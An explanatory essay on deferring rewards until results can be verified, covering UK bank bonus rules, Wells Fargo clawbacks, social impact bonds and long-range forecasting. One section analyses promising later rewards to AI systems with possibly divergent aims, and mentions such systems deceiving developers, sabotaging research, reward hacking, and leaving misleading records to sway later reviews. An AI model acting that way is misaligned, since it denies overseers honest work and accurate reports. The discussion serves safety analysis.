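The first UK rules on deferral required banks to hold back part of a bonus for at least three years. During that time a bank could cancel the unpaid part if it discovered misconduct or losses, a step regulators call *malus*. A parliamentary commission later concluded that three years was too short and that regulators should be able to require up to ten.

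*Strengthening the alignment of risk and reward* (PRA and FCA, 2015) required senior managers to wait three years for the first of their deferred bonus and seven years for the last. Managers with responsibility for risk had to wait five years, and other staff who could put the bank at serious risk had to wait three to five. Banks also had to be able to claw back bonuses for seven years after awarding them, or ten for a senior manager if an investigation was under way. Banks objected that staff would mentally write off money so far away and that salaries would have to rise to compensate. The regulators accepted that this might happen but gave more weight to how long the risks lasted.

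Ten years later they reversed much of this. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone, although the regulators had proposed five for senior managers. Banks can now pay deferred bonuses in equal parts from the first year. They must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. Previously, they had to defer 60% of the whole bonus once it reached £500,000.

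The table shows how much of a senior manager's £1 million bonus the bank could still cancel just after each anniversary of the award, if it defers no more than it must.

| Years since the award | 2015 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
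| 7 | £0 | £0 |

### The regulators' reasons

The PRA's main evidence was an internal analysis of how long banks took to discover the harm from bad decisions. Banks discovered the harm within four years in 70% of cases, but within three years in fewer than half. The PRA concluded that four years was long enough.

The same figures also give reason for concern, because more than half of the cases emerge after three years, when the bank may already have paid out three-quarters of the deferred bonus. The analysis counts cases rather than losses, so a small breach counts as much as a failed loan book. It covers reports from 2018 to 2022, a period without a banking crisis like that of 2008, and the regulators call its findings indicative rather than definitive. They had justified the seven-year rule partly by the length of the business cycle, about five to seven years, which had not changed.

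Another reason the regulators gave was that long deferral had led banks to pay more in salary, which a bank can't cancel or easily cut in a downturn. They cited *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022), a study of staff at six large UK banks. When longer deferral took effect in 2016, the total pay of affected staff rose by more than that of their colleagues, though some of the rise may reflect promotions, which the data did not record. Sakalauskaite and Harris found no evidence that longer deferral shrank bonuses relative to salaries. They did find such a shift under a different rule, the cap on bonuses that the UK abolished in 2023. The study is therefore better evidence that long deferral is expensive than that it moved pay out of bonuses.

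The regulators also wanted to make it easier for British banks to hire from abroad and from technology companies, since most other countries have shorter deferral periods. This is a reason to match other countries' periods whether or not those periods are long enough.

They pointed to several remaining safeguards. Banks are expected to freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and can reduce a later bonus for earlier misconduct. Clawback still applies for at least five years after an award. But recovering money that someone has already paid tax on and spent is much harder than withholding it.

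Banks have also been reluctant to penalise senior managers. In 80% of cases where a bank cancelled some employees' bonuses, no senior manager lost anything. Under the 2025 reform, banks should consider cutting the pay of managers higher in the reporting line, which could matter more than the length of deferral.

### The Wells Fargo clawbacks

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch staff demanding sales targets, and many met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Each account counted as a sale immediately, while the cost to the bank came years later.

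*Wells Fargo Board Blames Ex-CEO, Other Exec for Much of Fake Account* (Keller, 2017) reports that senior managers failed for more than a decade to act on warnings of spreading abuses. The bank dismissed thousands of employees, but its executives treated them as rogues and played down the dismissals when the board began to ask questions. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that in late 2015 leading directors urged the chief executive, John Stumpf, to remove Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network. He refused, calling her "the best banker in America", and she stayed for another six months.

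The scandal became public in September 2016, when regulators fined Wells Fargo. The bank's independent directors then commissioned an investigation. The resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. When the directors released it in April 2017, the board clawed back another $28 million from Stumpf and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options. The bank said its actions on executive pay totaled more than $180 million.

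The recovery of these large sums shows that a board can take back pay long after the conduct began. Tolstedt's options were easier to recover because she had not yet cashed them in. But the threat of losing pay probably did not influence either executive much beforehand. The board acted only after a public scandal, and an executive who expects the problem to stay hidden has little reason to fear a clawback.

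A longer deferral period would not have solved this, because most of the delay came from people being slow to act on harm that could already be detected. A customer with an unwanted account could have noticed it on the next statement, and the bank knew which employees it was dismissing and why. *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation* (Blake, 2017) reports that the investigation criticised Stumpf for being too slow to look into sales practices. He was also one of the people with the most to lose from an early investigation. According to Fortune's *Wells Fargo Claws Back Millions from Former Executives over Accounts Scandal* (2017), the directors laid most of the blame on Tolstedt and some of her team. They may well have been right, but they were judging events that happened under their own supervision.

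### What waiting costs and what it buys

Deferring pay usually costs banks money because employees value future money less than their employers do. Employees have mortgages to pay, may leave, and can't easily borrow against a bonus that the bank might cancel.

Suppose a banker discounts future money at 15% a year and her bank discounts it at 5%. To replace £100 now with a payment in five years that she values equally, the bank has to promise:

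100 × 1.15⁵ = £201

At the bank's own rate, the present cost of that promise is:

201 / 1.05⁵ = £158

The bank therefore pays 58% more, and the banker is no better off. The only thing the bank gets for the extra £58 is five years of evidence about her work.

Inderst and Opp (2019), in *Only Time Will Tell*, a paper written with Florian Hoffmann, work out when this evidence is worth its price. An employer can't see whether an employee has been careful, but can see whether a disaster happens. Let S(t) be the chance that no disaster has happened by year t. The information in a clean record is then:

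I(t) = 1 − S(t | careless) / S(t | careful)

This is 0 at the start, when careful and careless work look the same, and approaches 1 as a clean record becomes almost impossible for a careless employee. It can't fall, because an employer can ignore useless information.

If being careful costs the banker k in effort, the bank has to offer a bonus that she values today at k / I(t), payable only if the record is still clean. Early payment requires a very large bonus, because a careless banker would probably collect it too. Adding the cost of her impatience, the bank's total cost is:

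k × (1.15 / 1.05)ᵗ / I(t)

Suppose that careless lending raises the rate of disaster from 5% to 20% a year, and that k is £10,000.

| Years until payment | Information, I(t) | Bank's cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | £78,600 |
| 3 | 0.36 | £36,300 |
| 4 | 0.45 | £31,900 |
| 6.5 | 0.62 | £29,000 |
| 10 | 0.78 | £32,000 |

The bank spends least if it pays the bonus about six and a half years after the work, or about four years after if the banker discounts future pay at 25% a year. Each extra year of evidence reduces the bonus the bank has to offer, but the bank must also pay the banker more for the longer wait. After these dates, the extra pay for waiting is more than the saving.

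If a rival bank wants to hire the banker, her employer should generally pay her bonus sooner. It has to match the rival's offer anyway, so it can't save money by waiting for better evidence and offering a smaller bonus. Sometimes the best contract has two payments, an early one that mainly persuades her to stay and a late one that depends on results.

Early results can also mislead. In one of Inderst and Opp's examples, a short-term strategy has a 50% chance of success every year, while the desired long-term strategy becomes more likely to succeed each year. With one choice of numbers, its chance rises from 33% in the first year to 56% in the second. The best sign of the long-term strategy after two years is therefore a failure followed by a success, which has a 37% chance under the long-term strategy and 25% under the short-term one. An employer who paid a bonus for success in the first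 year would reward the short-term strategy.

### Why compulsory deferral can backfire

A bank that understood all this would choose a sensible payment date without being told to, so the case for regulation has to be that banks misjudge the date or that the date that suits them harms everyone else. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, argue that banks' choices harm others. If lenders expect the government to rescue a failing bank, they lend to it at low interest rates however risky it is. Shareholders then gain from risk without bearing all of the losses, so they pay bankers to take it.

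On this account, short-term bonuses reflect what a bank's shareholders want. A regulator who forces the bank to defer bonuses does not change that, and the shareholders can still rewrite the rest of the contract by changing the size of the bonus or replacing part of it with salary.

The rule works like a tax on incentives, and it makes banks safer only if it adds less to the cost of encouraging careful work than to the cost of encouraging careless work. An example with invented figures shows how it can make them less safe. Suppose a bank has to pay a bonus of £50,000 for a little care and £100,000 for a lot, and the extra care is worth £60,000 to shareholders. They will pay the additional £50,000. If a regulator then imposes a five-year delay that raises the cost of every bonus by 58%, the two bonuses cost £79,000 and £158,000. The extra care now costs £79,000, which is more than it is worth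 to shareholders, so they will no longer pay for it.

This leaves out the benefit of better evidence, which allows smaller bonuses and can outweigh the added cost of a moderate delay. Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral reliably improves risk management if the bankers have good offers elsewhere. For other bankers, the effect depends on how quickly evidence about their work arrives. In the model, a long enough deferral always worsens risk management. Requiring banks to claw back bonuses adds little, because a bank that has to defer pay will already choose to make it depend on what the bank learns. A clawback requirement helps only if it also covers salaries.

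In a summary of this work, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) conclude that regulators should first require shareholders to put more of their own money into the bank, so that they lose more if it fails, and then regulate pay as a supplement. The argument is persuasive if shareholders are the source of the problem, but weaker where managers deceive shareholders as well, which is closer to what happened at Wells Fargo.

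### Evidence on what deferral changes

Some of the clearest evidence that payment dates affect decisions comes from executives' shares. Companies often give executives shares that can't be sold until a later date, when they *vest*. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) found that when more of an executive's shares were due to vest, the company was more likely to buy back its own shares or announce a takeover, both of which can raise the share price in the short run. Returns were lower over the two to three years after these buybacks and the four years after these takeovers, and the companies were more likely to write down the value of the businesses they had bought.

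Companies usually fix vesting dates years ahead, so they are unlikely to have chosen the dates to coincide with a good moment for a takeover. The pattern is still a correlation, and a company might have set the dates to match a plan it already had. If the effect is real, deferring pay lengthens an executive's horizon only until the vesting date gets close. An executive whose shares all vest in year four has a very short horizon by that year. Spreading the payments out reduces the incentive to act around any one date, but it also means that some of the money arrives early.

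It is much harder to say whether the rules have made banks safer. Sakalauskaite and Harris describe a study by Kleymenova and Tuna, which found that after the UK introduced its pay rules, British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system than banks elsewhere. Cerasi and colleagues found that chief executives' pay became more sensitive to risk in countries that adopted the international standards. But these rules arrived as packages, while regulators were also making banks hold more capital, so neither study isolates the effect of deferral. A laboratory experiment by Harris and colleagues tested malus separately and found that it can reduce excessive risk-taking. But the participants played for small sums over an afternoon, so the experiment can't show how a banker treats a bonus that is seven years away.

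Banks also softened the rules' impact. Before 2016, some deferred a larger share of bonuses than they had to. When the compulsory period became longer, this extra deferral nearly halved for the affected staff. The effect was small because the extra deferral had averaged only about 5% of bonuses, but the theory predicts this kind of adjustment.

### Paying for results once they are known

Deferral changes when an employer pays for work it has already chosen. A funder can go further and pay nothing until the results are known, but a charity can't pay its staff with money it may receive in seven years. In a *social impact bond*, private investors pay for a programme at the start, and a government repays them with a return only if the programme meets agreed targets. The investors do the waiting because they can go without the money more easily than the charity can.

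The first such scheme began at Peterborough prison in England in 2010. Investors put up about £5 million to support men leaving prison after sentences of less than a year. They would get their money back, plus a return, if reconvictions in the year after release fell by at least 7.5% compared with similar men from other prisons. Reconvictions fell by 9% on this measure, and in 2017 the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year. Evaluators had matched the men on their records instead of assigning them at random, so part of the difference could reflect something the records left out.

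Judging a one-year outcome took almost seven years, because the programme had to recruit enough men, follow them and wait for the courts. In 2013, before the first results, the government announced a national reform of probation that cut the Peterborough scheme short.

The choice of measure matters even more when investors' money depends on it. A preschool scheme in Utah paid investors for each child who had seemed likely to need special education but did not go on to use it. In the first group, 110 children had seemed likely to need it, and only one used it. Critics pointed out that many of the others would probably never have needed it even without the preschool, and the scheme had no comparison group to show how many. In the Tennessee trial, which had a comparison group, children offered a preschool place were later more likely to have a special education plan than those who were not offered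 one.

*Retroactive funding* is more open-ended. A funder promises to reward useful work after its value has become clear, without choosing in advance who will do it or how. Optimism, a blockchain network, has run several rounds of this since 2021, mostly for software that people were already using. It is often easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be. But someone has to pay for the work before the reward arrives. Suppose a funder promises £100,000 in five years for a project with an even chance of success. An investor who discounts at 5% would pay up to about £39,000 for that promise now, and one who discounts at 15% would pay up to about £25,000. Investors who also doubt that the funder will keep its word will pay less, and for rewards twenty years away they may pay almost nothing.

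### Promising AI systems later rewards

A developer may ask an AI system to look for security holes or help with safety research, and not learn for years whether it did the work honestly. In 2025 the AI safety researchers Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed a form of deferred reward for this case, based on deals with systems whose aims might differ from their developers' aims. If a system cooperates now, people would reward it later, when they can better check what it did. The reward could be computing time, a donation to a cause, or a commitment to run the system again.

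Let R be the value of the reward to the system, d the weight it gives to rewards that come so late, and c the probability it assigns to the promise being kept. Let q₁ be the chance that later reviewers approve its conduct if it was honest, and q₂ the chance that they approve if it was not. If dishonesty would gain it G now, honesty is the better choice when:

R × d × c × (q₁ − q₂) > G

Suppose the system doesn't discount future rewards, thinks the promise has a 50% chance of being kept, and expects to be approved 90% of the time if it is honest and 40% if it is not. The reward then has to be worth more than four times the gain from dishonesty. If the system thinks the promise has only a 10% chance of being kept, the reward has to be worth more than twenty times that gain. The reward's value is multiplied by the discount factor, the chance that the promise is kept, and the difference between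 the two approval rates, so no reward is large enough if any of these is zero.

The weight d may well be zero, because training usually counts nothing that happens after an episode ends, so a system may have no preferences about later events. This is hard to check, since a model that has learned from human writing may respond to a promise as a person would without having any lasting preference. A developer could train a system to care about later rewards, but that could create the problem the reward was meant to solve. Longer horizons encouraged reward hacking in the MONA experiments, and a system that cares about the distant future has more to gain from deceiving people now. The proposal is easier to defend for systems that may already have such preferences, because little is lost by making an offer if it turns out they don't.

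Developers could do more to make offers of deferred pay to AI systems credible. A banker can sue to enforce a contract, but an AI system can't own property or sue, and usually can't check whether a company kept its earlier promises. Developers also routinely test models with invented situations, so a real offer looks much like another test. They could put money in an independent trust, publish a rule against making false offers, and build a record of following it. The system also has to exist when the payment is due. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the files of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which helps, though a company can fail or change hands.

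A binding promise raises a different objection, because it would oblige people in the future to give resources to a system even if they knew by then that its aims were harmful. Developers could limit this risk by promising only small rewards or by restricting how the system can use them, but either would make the offer less attractive to the system.

Honest conduct is easiest to verify when it leaves something to check. If a system reports a hidden flaw in its own code, engineers can look for the flaw, perhaps within days, so there may be no need to defer the reward for long. Research advice is much harder to verify. A project that fails after five years may have failed because of sabotage, an honest mistake or bad luck, so q₁ and q₂ could be almost equal. Better AI tools may help future reviewers tell these causes apart, but that isn't guaranteed.

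Rewarding a system based on a later verdict also gives it a reason to influence that verdict. It could leave misleading records or choose work whose faults are hard to find, much as Wells Fargo's executives played down the dismissals to their board. Clawback offers little protection against this. A developer can retrain a system it finds was dishonest, but if it has already replaced that system, the retraining applies to a successor that may have done nothing wrong.

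## Forecasting and scoring outcomes decades away

A ministry that can't wait until its pupils are adults to see how they turn out could ask skilled people or an AI system for a forecast and use it in place of the outcome. Unlike a surrogate index, a forecast doesn't need old records of the same outcome, so people can forecast events that have no such records, such as nuclear war. But the ministry has to know whether the forecasters are any good, and it would have to wait thirty years to test a thirty-year forecast directly.

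### How to score a forecast

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

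Suppose a forecaster believes that a new school has a 70% chance of filling its places, and her penalty is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, so exaggerating makes her expected score worse. If the penalty were the gap itself, without the square, exaggerating would improve her expected score, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

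The Brier score is less useful for rare events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81, although the second forecaster thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens, separates them more sharply, at 4.6 and 2.3.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Researchers can score very few old long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed such forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that many were too vague to judge and few gave probabilities. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the government has stopped collecting the relevant figures.

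The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some forecasts that avoid these problems. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely certain events were within 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions was about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion. The other, asked only in 1997, was about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers once all 25 years had passed, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. The table shows average Brier scores over the three horizons.

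| | Experts on the subject | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

When the nuclear experts gave an event a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their lead did not come from predicting danger everywhere. Over 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat a formula that was given the actual frequency of such changes in advance. Border experts had no advantage over other people, and errors on borders grew about 2.5 times as fast with the horizon. One possible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that specialists know how to interpret, while a border can move after a government suddenly collapses.

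The evidence is weaker than the scores make it look. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Three countries changed their nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The main comparison treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate tests, but the experts' lead probably depends heavily on those three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Their result is good evidence against the view that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but it can't show how many subjects are predictable.

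In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same answer for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better score doesn't help anyone choose between the hundred-year forecasts. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the experts would have scored worse, even with the same reasoning.

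### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People could trust some thirty-year forecasts sooner if accuracy over three years were a good surrogate for accuracy over thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that was partly a test of this idea. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, some of which extended to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

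Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
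| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress in language models lay behind all four mistakes, so they were not independent. But the forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Correcting all the forecasts towards faster progress would have improved those about AI and made those about green technology worse.

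Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides little evidence about whose long-run forecasts to believe. The tournament could easily have missed a weak relationship, because there were so few questions and superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The next set of answers is due in 2030.

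### Paying forecasters before anyone knows the answer

A replication market can pay its traders once someone repeats the study, but a forecaster has little reason to work hard for a payment due in 2056. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters immediately. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two separate groups, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to study the question carefully, her best guess at its median is her own best estimate of the outcome.

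Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers encourages careful work only if they expect others to work carefully. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. A quick search gives 100 million, while careful modelling would give 500 million. If all three give the quick answer, they all win, so none of them gains by doing the modelling. But if they know that one of them always works carefully, and believe that careful work leads everyone to the same number, the other two have to do the modelling as well to win.

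Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast figures that could soon be checked, such as oil prices and Covid cases about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to compete for prizes based on the real outcomes, to compete for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the full range of values each person thought possible, the second group did slightly worse than the first. So people will work about as hard to match skilled forecasters as to predict real outcomes. But the experiment can't show that skilled forecasters make useful forecasts about the distant future.

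If both groups make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards it. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had given the olympiad result a 40% chance and been scored against the superforecasters' median of 2.3%. If the penalty were the squared difference between the two forecasts, she would have lost 0.14 points, which she could have avoided by copying the median. Scored against the real outcome, she would have had a Brier score of 0.36 and the superforecasters 0.95 (lower is better), but by then the organisers would already have paid everyone.

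Karger and colleagues' mathematical model rules this out by assuming that each person's information is right on average. They address the related problem of a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't, and so has a reason to ignore that knowledge. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, and anyone who finds it can share it with the rest. Larger teams therefore help with obscure facts, but not with an assumption that everyone in the field shares. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock support the method but allow that its benefits may be limited to the near future. They argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

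### AI forecasters

A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). AI systems can answer far more cheaply, and over short horizons they now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

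All of these questions resolve within months. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring round, which covered events between January and May 2026, such as Tesla's first-quarter car deliveries. An AI system that estimates car deliveries well may still give no useful forecast of employment in 2056.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different test. But some of that test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system can therefore do well by staying close to the crowd's forecast, but a thirty-year question may have no crowd forecast worth copying.

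### Backtesting

In *backtesting*, researchers give a forecaster only the information available before some past date and score its forecasts of what followed. People can't forget the past thirty years, but a model trained only on data from 1996 or earlier could forecast 2026, and researchers could score its forecasts the same day.

In practice, information about the answers often leaks into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens, including through the choice of questions. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because the researchers already know the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published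 test, and 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, they got articles about American elections, a connection that became prominent only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Some pages also carry the wrong date. Even without a search engine, a model may contain information about events after its official training cutoff.

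Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so forecasting tests written from old news reports leave out some of the surprises that make forecasting hard. For example, if a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, and nobody later thinks to ask what its revenue was that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to consider that question.

A small leak of information about the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose that, without a leak, a model would give 60% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. That drop is three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would bring. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this fraction is the same whatever the leak-free forecast was.

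Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leaks doesn't work. Researchers compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended, and suspect a leak if the earlier scores are better. But training data is legitimately more informative about the months just after it ends than about later ones. When Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events too recent to be in any of their training data, four still appeared to have a leak. They recommend comparing the model with a similar one that can't have been trained on any of the answers. If both do better on older questions by the same amount, the reason is probably legitimate information in their training data.

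That remedy is hard to apply over thirty years. The comparison model would have to be trained on nothing from after 1996, and Zhang and Stadie note that a model with such old training data is too outdated to stand in for a current one. There are also few separate periods to test, since a century contains only three thirty-year periods that don't overlap. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several periods because one large event can decide many answers at once. In September 2024, for example, a forecaster who treated one candidate's victory in the US presidential election as certain had a fair chance of outscoring everyone who gave honest probabilities. Similarly, a model could do well in a thirty-year backtest because it happened to be right about one thing, such as the spread of the internet.

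### Training on questions with known answers

A developer can use old questions for training as well as testing, by rewarding a model for accurate forecasts. This can make a small model about as good as much larger ones at forecasting the next few months. Over longer periods, the order of the questions matters, because a model that has learned who won an election can easily "forecast" who won the primaries before it.

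Putting the questions in date order prevents this but shortens the horizon. By the time the model reaches a question about 2011, it has already learned what happened in 2010, so it practises forecasting one year ahead instead of fifteen. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that taught models to forecast without teaching them which events occurred, but they do not know of one. To practise a thirty-year forecast, a model would have to answer every question from the standpoint of 1996 before learning any of the answers. Once the model had learned the answers, the developer could not fairly test it on the same period again.

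### A thirty-year education policy

Suppose a government is deciding in 2026 whether children should start formal lessons at seven instead of five. It wants to know how the change would affect their employment and life satisfaction at 35, an age today's five-year-olds will reach in 2056.

It can check some things immediately, including whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. If she thinks there is a 4% chance each year that a later government will reverse the policy, and that the risk stays the same, the chance of a reversal within thirty years is:

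1 − (1 − 0.04)³⁰ = 0.71

If she also says that the policy will probably last until 2056, at least one of her answers is wrong. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the nuclear experts were more accurate and also came closest to this formula. But a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong about the 4%.

The government can also ask about results due sooner, such as the cost of the reform in 2028 or reading scores in 2031, and give more weight to forecasters who predict them well. But someone who correctly predicted that the test-score gains from the Perry preschool trial would fade could still have missed the fall in arrests.

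Old education trials would make a more relevant backtest. A researcher could ask a model to predict how small classes in Tennessee in the 1980s affected students' earnings at 27, but the answer is probably in current models' training data. Trials whose adult results don't exist yet would avoid this problem. For example, a model could forecast in 2026 what the children in Tennessee's pre-kindergarten trial will earn at 27. But few such trials exist, so a good score could easily be luck.

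Even a perfect record of predicting outcomes would not show that a forecaster understands a policy's effects. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with mask mandates during a pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government requires them than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, a government may be more likely to reform its schools when they are failing. Forecasters should therefore predict what would happen if the reform began at once and nothing else changed, and what would happen without it. Only one of these futures will occur, so nobody can score the predicted difference unless the government introduces the reform in a random half of its districts.

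Past results also can't show how often the future will break with the past. Suppose that in backtests, events to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance did happen 70% of the time. The government now asks her whether the reform will raise employment, and she again says 70%. If there is a 40% chance that AI will change work so much by 2056 that her answer is no better than a coin toss, the government should lower the figure to:

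0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62

The 40% figure matters as much as her record, and we can't estimate it from a backtest. It is a forecast about AI, the subject on which the tournament's forecasters did badly over only three years. Employment at 35 may also mean something different by then, or the government may no longer measure it.

The government still has to choose, and a forecast from people with a good record is probably better than one from people without one. It can ask for new forecasts every few years and change the policy if the predicted outcomes get worse. About thirty more intakes of children will have started school by the time it can score the original forecast in 2056.
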